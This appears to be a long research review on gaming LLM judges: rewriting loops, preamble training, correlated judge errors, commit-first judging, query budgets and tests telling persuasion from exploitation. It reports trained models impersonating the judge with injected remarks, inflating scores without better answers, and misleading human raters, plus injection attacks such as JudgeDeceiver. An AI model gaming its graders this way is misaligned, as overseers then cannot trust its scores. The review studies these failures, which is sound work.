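The result closest to a rewriting loop involved no training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, the judge picked the one it scored highest, and hidden tests checked whether that program worked. Compared with taking a single program per problem, picking from 16 raised the share that worked only from 0.27 to 0.29, while the judge's pass rate went from 0.20 above the true rate to 0.59 above it. Any randomness in the judge's verdicts would widen that gap, because the same verdicts were used to select the programs and to compute the judge's pass rate.

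### Why a panel with a shared blind spot doesn't help

Requiring several judges to all accept an answer is a useful defense only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges accepts 60% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.6³, or about 22%, of wrong answers get past all three. If they all accept the same wrong answers, 60% get through, the same as with one judge.

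Zhou's panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma was close to the second case. In one run, it unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Independent judges with the same error rates would have unanimously accepted 47%, and the strictest of the three accepted 57% on its own. When Zhou used the panel as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A judge outside the panel also accepted more wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%.

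Judges share errors even when nobody is optimizing against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges, and the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. The standard formula for correlated votes shows why adding judges doesn't help. If the average correlation between votes is r, then n judges count as

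n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Nine judges count as two when r is about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would count as fewer than 2.3.

Judges can share a blind spot because they make the same mistake when solving the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models that were less accurate, because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it themselves. Judges may also accept a wrong answer that looks plausible even when they can solve the problem. This seems to have happened in Zhou's experiment, since the Qwen judge could solve 93% of the problems on its own.

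### Making the judge commit to its own answer

A judge that can solve a problem should be able to recognize a wrong answer to it. Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the answer when unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The next version required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing, and to pass an answer only if it matched. Gozel calls this commit-first judging. The false acceptance rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the answer under review throughout.

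The rate is so low because, under the matching rule, a wrong answer can pass only if the judge has made the same mistake. If the answer under review doesn't influence the judge's own, the rate of false acceptances can't exceed the judge's error rate, which was about 0.07. It will usually be much lower, because two wrong answers rarely match. The earlier rate of 0.719 was about ten times this limit, so the judge that was told to solve the problem can't have been relying on an independent solution.

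The comparison may exaggerate the importance of committing. Zhou's ordinary judge replied in at most 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, giving only two scores followed by an explanation. If the judge told to solve the problem had to use the same format, it could not write out a calculation before giving its score. Part of the improvement could then come simply from doing the calculation.

The figure of 0.012 comes from only 128 questions and amounts to about one wrong answer, but a larger test supports it. Zhou had the judge solve all 1,319 test questions without seeing the candidate answers, then accepted only candidates that matched the judge's own answers. False acceptances were again about 1%, and 97% of correct answers passed. Using this method as the training reward also prevented the inflation, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Even with this reliable reward, the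 model's accuracy at mathematics hardly changed in this short training run.

Commit-first judging makes the quality of the verdict depend on how well the judge can answer the question itself. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that a model's skill at answering questions usually predicts its skill at judging only weakly, but predicts it better when the model uses its own answer as the reference. This puts weak solvers at a disadvantage. In Zhou's coding test, committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion, which got most of the problems wrong.

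Current models have the same limitation. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, ran a loop in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight versions of a short program in each of twelve rounds, with the best two used to start the next round. Half of the score came from tests available to the loop, and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Hidden tests measured whether the programs worked. The table counts programs, out of 96, that scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. Each task had two runs per method.

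| Task | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the first task, the programs also merged intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge described this accurately and praised it. With commit-first judging, Opus happened to commit to a correct solution, but it might not do so every time, because it solved the task in only one of three separate attempts. In the second task, Opus's own solution accepted badly formed input. One run ended with a loop score of 0.99, but its programs scored exactly the same on the hidden tests as that faulty solution.

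Gozel tested four small tasks, and the other two were so easy that no gap appeared under either method. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated judges. Still, the results fit the matching rule, because a loop that can't raise its score by making a wrong program look good can still raise it by reproducing the judge's mistake.

### Limits of the mathematics tests

Zhou's writer had to reply in a fixed format with its usual reasoning switched off, which is probably why its accuracy was only 0.20 when the same model could solve 93% of the problems as a judge. This low accuracy left a lot of room for inflation. If the writer's accuracy had been 0.93, the judge's score could have exceeded it by at most 0.07. The coding test is less open to this objection because it allowed long reasoning, but it used selection instead of training.

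The models were also small. The experiment by Kenton and colleagues used a much stronger writer, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which could reason privately before it answered. Its judge was the weaker Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems. The writer's accuracy started slightly below that. Training on the judge's verdicts raised it to a peak of 72.6%, and training on the true answers raised it to 77.3%. So the writer learned some real mathematics from the judge's rewards before its accuracy began to fall.

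The later decline came with crude tricks. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic, which is closer to prompt injection than to better wording. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues report that a model trained alone on a judge's rewards learned to fool the judge in every setup they tried.

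A judge that has the right answer is harder to fool, but it can still be fooled. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied judges that compare an answer with a reference. Some of these judges accept meaningless replies, such as a single opening brace. The model being trained wrote such replies in only 19 of 174,760 samples, and no trick took hold in 300 steps of ordinary training. The researchers then planted the tricks in the model before training, and one or more took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems but in none of 12 runs on easy ones.

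In all 12 runs, the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest product of how often the model wrote it and how often the judge accepted it. The trick with the highest acceptance rate took hold first in only six runs. A flaw in a judge is therefore harmless until the model writes an answer that exploits it. A problem's difficulty also matters because the training method compares several answers to the same problem. On a hard problem, the trick may be the only answer in the group that earns a reward, so it changes the weights more.

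All these tests require a task with a checkable answer. A judge can't commit to one essay and reject every essay that differs. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric instead, but didn't test this.

### Training a model to write preambles

In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) extended training against a judge to open-ended questions. They left the answering model unchanged and trained a second model to write a preamble, a set of instructions that the answering model reads before the question.

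For each training question, the preamble writer produced two preambles, and the answering model used each to produce an answer. The judge, Command R+, scored both answers from 1 to 10 without access to the preambles. Training then made the preamble whose answer scored higher more likely. The longest run had 1,000 steps with 64 questions each, or up to 128,000 calls to the judge. Once trained, the preamble writer can handle a new question without calling the judge.

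The researchers tested the method on MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. The table shows average scores from five runs.

| Answering model | No preamble | With preamble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.93 | 0.64 |
| Command R | 7.83 | 8.18 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 8.22 | 0.16 |

Command R7B had the most room to improve and was the only model for which the researchers tuned the training settings. They compared the preambles with simpler tricks such as padding, invented citations and false endorsements. The best of these tricks raised Command R7B's score by 0.32 points.

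The gains transferred fairly well to other judges. With preambles trained against Command R+, Command R7B's answers gained 0.49 points when GPT-3.5 was the judge, 0.42 with Claude Haiku and 0.31 with GPT-4o-mini. Results were weaker on Arena-Hard, a different benchmark scored from 0 to 100. The gain there was 3.5 points with the original judge but only 1.2 with GPT-4, small enough to be noise. Preambles trained for one answering model also helped others, though usually less.

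The answers written with a preamble were hard to detect because nobody had edited them. Sixteen annotators who knew about the possible attacks flagged 14% of them and 12% of ordinary answers. The annotators flagged every answer that had a false endorsement. A filter for unusually unpredictable wording missed 90% of the preamble answers, at a setting that wrongly flagged up to 5% of ordinary ones.

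The preambles for the Command models mostly gave sensible advice on how to structure an answer, but those for Llama repeated phrases and turned into apparent nonsense when the preamble writer received no instructions. They still raised scores, while random strings of the same length did not.

The higher scores don't seem to reflect better answers. On mathematics and reasoning questions, the three answering models were right 45.9% of the time without preambles and 44.2% with them. The judge had reference answers for these questions but still scored the answers written with preambles higher. Alazraki and colleagues suspect it was responding to their neater layout, with separate paragraphs and clear headers.

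Because the accuracy figures combine three models and two subjects, they could hide a real improvement by one model in one subject. The judge's score for Command R7B's mathematics answers rose from 3.43 to 6.51, which accounts for about 60% of the model's overall gain. But expert annotators who didn't know which answers had used a preamble also rated Command R7B's answers in all subjects, and their average rating rose by only 0.02, from 6.22 to 6.24. It would have risen by almost 0.4 if they had seen the same improvement as the judge in mathematics and none elsewhere.

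## How many rounds and queries large gains take

Training the preamble writer took up to 128,000 calls to the judge. Rewriting a single text takes far fewer. The main experiments used between one and about two thousand calls per text, and searches that used more calls didn't reliably gain more.

### The budgets side by side

The table shows the budget per text. Gains are averages, given as a share of the range of possible scores.

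| Study | Text edited | Feedback | Rounds × candidates × scores = judge calls | Gain | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Whole paper | One review | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 5% | No threshold |
| Hatzel and colleagues | Whole paper, one small edit per round | One review per round | 10 × 1 × 1 = 10 | 0.2 standard deviations | Any rise |
| Yang and colleagues, repackaging | Whole paper except the evidence | Three reviews per round | 8 × 1 × 3 = 24 | 10–16% | Rise of at least one point out of ten |
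| Yang and colleagues, BITE | Chatbot answer | Score | 25 × 1 × 1 = 25 | 27–30% | Any rise |
| Li and colleagues | Abstract | Scores | 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 | 10–15%, successes only | Statistically significant rise |
| Kaneko | Abstract | Scores | 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 | 10–50%, depending on conference and attacker model | No threshold |

Eight rounds is the maximum for repackaging, and BITE's figures are for pointwise tests. For the meaning-preserving strategy with GPT 5.4 Mini, Li and colleagues used eight candidates per round, which brings the total to 240 calls. Their headline success rate of 38% takes the best of three strategies for each paper, so it required three searches per paper, or 360 calls with Gemini and 480 with GPT, not counting the final reviews.

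Gains expressed as a share of the scale still aren't comparable, because the starting scores and the kinds of text differ. BITE's answers started above 6 on a scale that ends at 9 and finished at about 8.5, so they gained 83% of the points still available. Kaneko's best ICLR abstracts gained 38% of theirs. The loop can also change all of a chatbot answer, whereas a paper's fixed experiments hold its score down.

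The success rates differ even more. In an appendix, the BITE study replaces its "any rise" rule with a stricter one, a rise of at least one point or a reversed verdict. Li and colleagues use a significance test, so their threshold depends on how much the judge's scores vary. With eight reviews before and eight after, a paper needs a rise of roughly 0.7 points if single reviews have a standard deviation of 0.8, but only about 0.2 points if the standard deviation is 0.2. The same rewrite could therefore succeed with one judge and fail with a noisier one.

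### Lucky winners

A loop keeps the version with the highest score, and when the judge is noisy, that score is usually too high. Suppose a single review has a standard deviation of 0.8 points and each of 20 candidates gets six reviews. The averages have a standard deviation of 0.8/√6, or 0.33. Even if all 20 candidates are equally good, the highest average will typically be 1.87 standard deviations, or about 0.6 points, above their true score.

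In general, the expected inflation is

σ × e(n) / √m

where σ is the standard deviation of one score, m is the number of scores per candidate, n is the number of candidates, and e(n) is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. e(n) grows slowly, from 1.87 for 20 candidates to 2.83 for 256. The formula assumes equally good candidates. If some really are better, the winner owes more to merit and less to luck.

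The formula also helps in deciding how to divide a fixed number of judge calls between new candidates and repeated scores. With 120 calls, the inflation is 2.1 points for 120 candidates scored once each, 0.6 for 20 candidates scored six times each, and 0.2 for five candidates scored 24 times each, though five candidates leave the loop little to choose from.

A lucky score can also waste queries. In hill climbing, a version that wins with a lucky average keeps that average, and later candidates have to beat it, so the loop may reject real improvements for several rounds.

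Fresh scores remove the inflation because they did not influence the choice. Their average is correct in expectation, no matter how many candidates the loop compared. Collecting eight fresh scores for each of the two versions adds 16 calls to a 120-call search.

Li and colleagues appear to have done this. Neither Baumann's team nor Hatzel's selected versions by score, so neither had to correct for a winner that scored well by luck. Repackaging did select by score, but its reviewers scored so consistently that luck hardly affects the result. Luck could have inflated Kaneko's and BITE's gains more, and BITE's reported score is the highest one so far.

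*AppliedScientist* (2026), which describes a system that revises papers in response to AI reviews, reports a similar figure. The average score for 30 papers rose from 5.37 to 6.53 over five rounds, but the second number uses each paper's best revision. The study also used a separate reviewer for evaluation, which is a better check than the best score because the rewriting model never received its reviews.

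### Low first scores

A second error arises before the loop starts. A text's first score is partly luck, and a group of texts chosen for low first scores contains more unlucky ones than lucky ones. Their scores tend to rise when the judge scores them again, even if nobody changes a word. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose the true scores of a set of papers have a standard deviation of 1 point and single reviews add noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. Then 1/(1 + 0.8²), or 61%, of the variance in first scores comes from differences in true scores. A paper whose first review is 2 points below average will be 1.2 points below on average in a second review, a gain of 0.8 points without any editing. If the first score is an average of eight reviews, the expected gain is about 0.15 points.

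Kaneko's sample is the most exposed to regression to the mean because its papers were chosen for low AI scores. His plain-paraphrasing control partly guards against this, since those papers had passed the same filter and regression should have raised their scores too. Measured against that control, the largest ICLR gain falls from 2.2 to 1.8 points and the largest NeurIPS gain from 2.5 to 2.3.

Choosing weak papers is harmless if the choice relies on someone other than the judge. Hatzel and colleagues included papers that human reviewers had rejected. When the AI judge scored these again without edits, 26% went up and 29% went down, so scores did not drift upward. Li and colleagues also picked papers using earlier conference decisions and scores, then collected eight new reviews as the baseline. But they also used this baseline to separate low-rated papers from borderline ones. Using different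 reviews for the sorting and the baseline would prevent regression to the mean from affecting that comparison too. Baumann's team avoided regression to the mean by drawing papers at random.

### Two results for the same method

Kaneko's method gained far more in his own study than in the rerun by Yang and colleagues. With Sonnet 4 as the attacker model, the ratings of his ICLR papers rose by 1.8 or 2.2 points, depending on how much of the paper the attacker could read. The rerun gained 0.46 points with Sonnet 4 as both attacker and reviewer, and 0.27 with Sonnet 4.5. Room for improvement can't explain the difference, because Kaneko's ICLR papers started at 4.2 on average and those in the rerun started at 3.88 and 4.33.

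The rerun was much shorter, using 72 calls if each of its 24 abstracts got three reviews, about a twenty-eighth of the original number. But a bigger sample alone wouldn't produce a fourfold gain. If both searches drew abstracts from the same normal distribution of quality, the best of 256 would exceed the average by only about 45% more than the best of 24 would. To do that, the longer search would need to build on its earlier successes. Kaneko reports that scores trended upward over all 32 rounds, but a curve that tracks the best score so far could not fall.

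Both statistical errors could also have inflated the original result, and the rerun was less prone to them. It used papers with moderate scores, and its reviewers ran at a temperature of 0.1, so there was little random variation in scores to select from. The difference in feedback can't explain the gap, since the rerun's attacker model received full reviews and Kaneko's received only scores.

The short search by Li and colleagues supports the lower figures, since its average gain over all papers was probably similar. It is therefore reasonable to expect a short search on an abstract to gain a third to half a point. A full search might gain much more, but showing that would require a rerun with all 2,048 calls, fresh final scores and papers that the judge had not already marked down.

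The dispute also affects the repackaging study's claim that its method is both stronger and more efficient than Kaneko's. The method clearly needs fewer calls, but its average gain of 1.21 points is within the range Kaneko reported for ICLR, so the claim that it is stronger depends on the shortened rerun.

### What saves queries

Being able to edit more text seems to save the most queries. In the repackaging study, a single rewrite of the whole paper gained nearly three quarters as much as the search through 24 abstracts with Sonnet 4, and almost as much with Sonnet 4.5. The research agent, which also revised whole papers, gained about twice as much as the abstract search.

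The evidence on written comments is mixed. In *AppliedScientist*, revisions guided by a reviewer consistently scored higher than revisions guided by the same self-review prompt in every round. Comments also helped in the patent experiment, but not in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*. Full reviews didn't help in the rerun of Kaneko's method either, perhaps because rewriting an abstract can't fix a complaint about missing experiments. Comments probably save queries only when the attacker model is free to act on them.

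Starting from a low score also helps, and the control by Hatzel and colleagues rules out regression to the mean as the cause. Cosmetic editing raised the scores of 42% of the papers that people had rejected, compared with 26% whose scores rose without edits. Among accepted papers, the figures were 33% and 28%.

Prior knowledge of what judges like can help an attacker more than access to the judge's internals. Yang and colleagues compared BITE with JudgeDeceiver, a prompt-injection attack that uses the judge's internal gradients to choose its wording. After 25 steps, JudgeDeceiver gained nothing against any of three small judges. After 600 steps, it gained 1.0 point against a Llama model and 2.0 against a Qwen model, while BITE gained 1.5 and 1.9 in 25 rounds. Yang and colleagues state that BITE won even against 600 steps, which is true for Llama but not for Qwen. Against the third judge,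 which reasons before it answers, JudgeDeceiver never gained anything and BITE gained 2.0.

### Where the gains level off

Most rounds of a long loop produce no accepted version. Repackaging accepted about two and a half versions per eight-round run, so each accepted version took roughly ten reviews. Gaps in the evidence held down its later scores. BITE's scores leveled off because an answer with 8.5 points out of 9 can gain only half a point more.

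The best evidence on longer searches for abstracts is a test by Li and colleagues on a single paper, where 50 rounds roughly tripled the short search's gain. They say the larger budget was about 17 times the usual one, but their settings imply 13 or 27 times as many reviews. Some of the extra gain may be luck, because the long search compared 200 candidates.

Kaneko tested 16, 32 and 64 rounds on a separate set of papers and chose 32. He also tested 4, 8 and 16 candidates and the same numbers of reviews, and chose 8 of each. The paper doesn't give the scores for the other settings, so it's unclear whether 64 rounds gave no further gain or cost too much.

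### A theoretical minimum

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, try to calculate the fewest queries that any attack on a language model could need. They treat the attack as an attempt to learn a hidden property T, such as the text of a secret system prompt. Each reply Z gives away some information about T, which they measure in bits as the mutual information I(Z;T). If no query can reveal more than I_max bits, their theorem puts the number of queries N needed for an error rate of at most ε at

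N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I_max

For an error rate of 1%, the numerator is 6.6 bits. The attacker would need at least 67 queries at 0.1 bits per query, or at least 14 queries at 0.5 bits per query. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the numerator only to 10 bits.

The theorem assumes that T stays fixed during the attack and that each reply depends only on the query, T and independent random noise. The attacker may choose each query based on earlier replies. The proof shows that the replies together give at most N × I_max of information, and compares this total with the amount the attacker needs.

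As stated, the formula fails for yes-or-no properties. If T is equally likely to be yes or no and one reply reveals it completely, then I_max is 1 bit and a single query is enough. The formula demands seven for an error rate of 1%. The mistake is in the amount of information needed, because a balanced yes-or-no property contains only one bit. For K equally likely possibilities, Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a version that does hold:

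N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂K − 1) / I_max

At an error rate of 1%, this supports the simpler formula only if K is at least about 210. A secret prompt meets that condition because it has far more possible values, but a flag for whether a jailbreak succeeds has only two and does not. When replies are noisy, the number of queries grows with log(1/ε), because the attacker needs repeated evidence to be more certain. In that case, the simpler formula is a rough guide to scaling rather than a strict minimum.

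The experiments fit that reading. Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models with jailbreaks, attempts to extract system prompts, and attempts to recover text the models were supposed to have forgotten. Attacks that adapted to the replies needed about half as many queries when twice as much information leaked. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries, those who also saw the word probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen.

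None of these experiments involved a judge's scores, but the same measure shows why scores are a slow way to learn about a judge. A win or loss carries at most one bit of information. A rating on ICLR's six-value scale carries at most log₂6, or about 2.6 bits, and less if the rating is noisy, while a written review can carry far more.

However, the theorem doesn't set a minimum for raising a score, because a rewriting loop only has to produce a text that the judge scores higher, without identifying anything about the judge. The attacker model may do that on its first attempt. In the BITE study, a single rewrite for clarity, without feedback, raised the score by at least one point on 64% of AlpacaEval's objective questions.

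## Whether the gains come from persuasion or from exploiting the judge

The number of queries behind a gain doesn't show whether the text deserved it, since even a single rewrite for clarity can raise a score either because the answer became easier to follow or because the judge scores polished prose higher. In the deposit case, a gain counted as persuasion if a careful, competent evaluator would share it, and as a judge exploit if not. Researchers have five kinds of test to tell the two apart, and each can mislead.

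### Blind human ratings

The most direct test is to have careful people rate the original and the rewrite without knowing which is which. If their ratings rise as much as the judge's, the gain comes from persuasion. If only the judge's scores rise, the judge is rewarding something people don't value.

Hatzel and colleagues say the best experiment for papers would be to have people review both versions, but they consider this virtually impossible once the edits have been made. New reviewers could still read both versions, so the obstacle may be mainly cost. Human scores are noisy, and in the same study two people's overall scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.26. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and different people read the two versions, an experiment would need about 140 reviews of each version, pooled across papers, for an 80% chance of detecting a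 half-point rise.

Human ratings can mislead when readers can't check a text. The readers of the college essays couldn't know that GPT-4 had invented the writer's friend Lisa. Researchers can also ask people the wrong question. Kaneko, and Yang and colleagues in their repackaging study, asked whether the two versions had the same content. The answers help describe the edits, but they don't show which version deserved the higher score.

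### A judge outside the loop

A second judge is much cheaper than a panel of readers. To see what it can prove, split the gain into parts:

gain with the loop's judge = M + S + P + L

gain with another judge = M + S + P′

M is the part the text deserves. S comes from tastes the judges share, P and P′ from tastes peculiar to each judge, and L from lucky scores. The loop never optimized for the second judge, so P′ is often close to zero. A gain that disappears with the second judge therefore came mostly from P or L. A gain that survives may come from real merit (M) or shared tastes (S), and the second judge's score doesn't show which.

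Some evidence suggests that S is large for AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Noise in the human scores explains part of this difference, since human reviewers' scores correlated at only about 0.14 with each other in a sample of the same data. If all the reviewers had measured the same quality with different amounts of noise, the correlation between AI and human scores would have been about √(0.49 × 0.14), or 0.26. The actual correlation of 0.15 is lower, which suggests that the AI reviewers share preferences that human reviewers don't. This estimate is rough, because the AI scores seem to cover only 60 papers.

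Judges can also share a blind spot because they lack the same information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what three judges could see on seven benchmarks, and this mattered more than which judge they used. In one test, a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the material the answers had to respect. On instruction following and question answering, the final answers were worse than the originals. For instruction following, the loss grew with each round and also appeared with a judge from a second model family. A useful second judge may therefore need to see more than the first, such as the source documents.

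A gain that doesn't transfer to a second judge can mislead too, because that judge may have the opposite bias. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared answers that explicitly mentioned facts about the user with answers that didn't. Several openly available judges favored the explicit answers. Human raters were almost indifferent, with a gap of 0.03, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the explicit answers 0.39 lower. An answer tuned to the openly available judges would lose points with Sonnet, although people would like it about as much as before.

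The same study found that models that often mention such facts in their own answers give more credit, as judges, to answers that include them. The correlation was 0.90, but the p-value of 0.04 implies that it covers only about five models. If this pattern holds generally, the second judge should at least come from a different family than the attacker model.

### Why the transfer results conflict

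BITE's style edits seldom transferred to other judges, but much of the gain from rewritten abstracts did. In mathematics, judges from several developers accepted the same wrong answers. These results conflict partly because the studies measured transfer differently. The table compares them by the share of the original gain that remained with another judge.

| Text | Gain with the original judge | Share kept with other judges |
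|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 1.5–1.8 points | 31–61% |
| Repackaged papers | 1.42 points | 62% |
| Answers written with preambles | 0.64 points | 48–77% |
| Wrong mathematics answers, judges from other developers | 25.5 percentage points more accepted | 35% and 60% |
| Wrong mathematics answers, larger judges from the same family | 25.5 percentage points more accepted | 77% and 97% |
| Style edits | 1.3–2.0 points | Not reported as an average |

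By this measure, the wrong answers transferred to other developers' judges about as well as the abstracts did. The high acceptance rates for wrong answers made the transfer look stronger than it was. The Gemma judge, for instance, accepted most wrong answers even before training.

For BITE, Yang and colleagues counted how many of the answers that gained with one judge also gained with another. An answer whose score stayed the same counted as a failure, and ties are common when a judge gives whole numbers. An answer that the second judge already rated near the top also had little room to gain. But these two effects probably don't explain all the failures. If most answers had kept half of a two-point gain, they would usually have passed, because any increase was enough.

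The rest of the difference probably comes from what each method optimizes. BITE adapts its edits to one judge, and judges score features such as special characters differently, so P is likely to be large. (Judges share a preference for longer answers, which should have helped transfer, so the low success rates are somewhat puzzling.) By contrast, an abstract affects how any judge interprets the paper's claims. Training on a judge's verdicts makes wrong answers more plausible, and any judge without the right answer has to rely partly on plausibility.

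In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, training produced 255 answers that judges from three developers all newly accepted. For 117 of them, none of the three judges had accepted the answer given before training. Because accuracy didn't rise, this transfer between judges is strong evidence that they share a blind spot. A similar rate of transfer for abstracts doesn't support the same conclusion, because a better abstract may deserve a higher score from every judge.

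### A known right answer

When a task has a right answer, researchers can check the judge's verdicts against it. If training or selection makes a judge accept more wrong answers, that increase comes from exploiting the judge, even if every available judge accepts those answers. The same check can also reveal persuasion, as when better arguments help a judge pick the correct side of a debate.

Its main weakness is that the experiment may exaggerate the problem. The 74-point gap in the mathematics study arose with the writer's usual reasoning switched off. In a single run with step-by-step reasoning on, the gap was 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, the judge's pass rate ended slightly below accuracy.

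Correctness may also be only part of what a score measures. If the rubric gives credit for a clear explanation, the score can deservedly rise while accuracy stays the same. There is no answer key for the quality of an essay or the importance of a paper.

### Edits that hold the content fixed

If a loop can't change a paper's data or methods, a higher soundness score can't come from better experiments. This test can therefore show that a judge responds to presentation, but not whether that response is justified.

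Rewriting may also change a paper's content, even though the rules forbid it. Human raters found partial differences in the main claims of the repackaged papers. Hatzel and colleagues found that their most successful editing prompt often used "refactoring", which can substantially restructure a paper, although the rules were supposed to allow only cosmetic changes.

An edit can change how much the reader learns about the evidence without changing the evidence itself. The strategies for adversarial repackaging include "claim surgery", which scales back overstated claims, and one that removes direct admissions of insufficient experiments. Neither changes the data, but a careful reviewer would welcome the first and object to the second. Whether an edit clarifies or manipulates depends on whether the framing matches the science, and Yang and colleagues point out that readers can't determine this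 from the text alone.

### Subtracting a separate measure of quality

Another approach is to measure quality separately and subtract the gain in quality from the gain in the judge's score. If the judge's score rises by 2 points and expert ratings on the same scale rise by 0.5, the remaining 1.5 points need another explanation.

The result depends on how accurate the separate measure is. A real improvement that the measure misses will look like an exploit, while an exploit will go unnoticed if the measure shares the judge's biases. Subtracting the effect of style instead of quality has the same problem. With BITE, the statistical correction alone would have suggested that style hardly mattered, but rewriting every answer in a plain style removed most of the gain.

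*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on rewriting web pages so that AI search tools cite them, recommends checking each dimension of a judge's scores against a human sample. It also recommends keeping one observable measure that doesn't depend on a judge, such as clicks. Such a measure would show whether a higher score has any effect outside the judge, but people also click on misleading pages.

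### Verdicts on the main experiments

In the table, "exploit shown" means a test has ruled out merit as the explanation for a substantial part of the gain, though not necessarily all of it. "Untested" means no test has separated merit from the judges' preferences.

| Case | Most informative evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-3.5 (Pan and colleagues) | Blind readers and a fresh copy of the judge gave lower scores than the judge in the loop | Exploit shown |
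| Essays, GPT-4 (Pan and colleagues) | Readers' scores also rose in later rounds, but GPT-4 invented details | Mixed |
| Abstracts (Kaneko; Li and colleagues) | Part of the gain transferred, but nobody compared the quality of the versions | Untested |
| Single rewrite of a paper (Baumann and colleagues) | Two of five papers read closely had unsupported additions | Exploit shown in those two, otherwise untested |
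| Small edits to a paper (Hatzel and colleagues) | Only the loop's own judge scored the edited papers | Untested |
| Repackaged papers (Yang and colleagues) | Some edits answered a criticism and others only reworded the problem | Mixed |
| Style edits with BITE (Yang and colleagues) | Plain rewriting removed most of the gain, and some edits added false claims | Exploit shown |
| Preambles (Alazraki and colleagues) | Accuracy and expert ratings stayed flat | Exploit shown |
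| Mathematics answers (*More Convincing, Not More Correct*) | The judge accepted more wrong answers | Exploit shown |
| Single advocates (Khan and colleagues) | More persuasive advocates made the judge less accurate | Exploit shown |
| Debates with checked quotations (Khan and colleagues) | More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate | Persuasion shown |
| Appeal cases (Suttle and Lillis) | Judges and law graduates agreed on the best advocate but not the worst | Mixed |

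The verdicts for scientific papers are the least settled. These are also the cases where people have the strongest motive to run a loop.

### The case for persuasion

Good framing helps human readers too. An abstract that replaces a vague claim with a specific result tells any reviewer more about the paper, and the repackaging study describes one of its strategies this way. If a reviewer had missed a paper's main contribution because it was hard to find, a higher score after the rewrite corrects a mistake.

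Ordinary revision also produces large gains. The non-adversarial research agent achieved more than half of the repackaging attack's gain, and a single rewrite for clarity achieved about half of BITE's. Much of what these loops do therefore overlaps with normal editing. BITE's designers started from GPT-4.1-mini answers, which they considered high-quality, to limit real improvements. But the judges' starting scores left plenty of room for improvement, so some original answers may have had faults that a clarity rewrite fixed.

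The reviser's goal affects how we judge the reviser, but not whether the text deserves its score, which depends on the text itself. Nobody asked the essay loop to fool its judge, and with GPT-3.5 it still produced inflated scores.

The debate result is stronger evidence because the researchers knew the right answers. Optimizing both sides for persuasiveness made the judge more accurate, which would be unlikely if persuasion worked mainly by exploiting the judge. But this result depended on an opponent and on quotations the judge could trust, and most rewriting loops have neither.

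### The case for exploitation

Rewritten abstracts raised soundness scores although the experiments were the same, and greater precision can't excuse the gains from overclaiming.

In the paper whose score rose from 3 to 6, one of the judge's criticisms was that the new measure correlated highly with an existing one. This criticism disappeared once the discussion presented the two measures as complementary. Answering it would have required showing cases where the measures disagree and the new one is right, but the revision included no new results of this kind.

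Another criticism in the same paper is harder to classify. The reviewer softened its complaint about a missing comparison with other information measures after the revision added an explanation of why estimating one of them was impractical. Yang and colleagues object that the reviewer mistook an explanation written after the criticism for a deliberate choice, but a human reviewer couldn't tell the difference from the text either. A correct explanation is a reason to soften the criticism no matter when the author thought of it, but if the comparison would have been easy, the gain is an exploit.

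Wrong answers provide the clearest evidence, because better presentation can't make them correct. Together with the flat expert ratings for preambles, they show that optimization can raise scores without improving the text, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Researchers designed many of these experiments to find weaknesses, so it would be a mistake to assume that the gap in mathematics is the same size for rewritten abstracts.

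### When people fall for the same rhetoric

Convincing mistakes can also fool people. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* cites two studies of this. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people, and models trained to predict people's preferences, sometimes prefer a convincingly written answer to a correct one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen and colleagues (2025), studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The trained models became better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, but not at answering correctly. The evaluators had only a few minutes per answer, so the result applies best to hurried readers.

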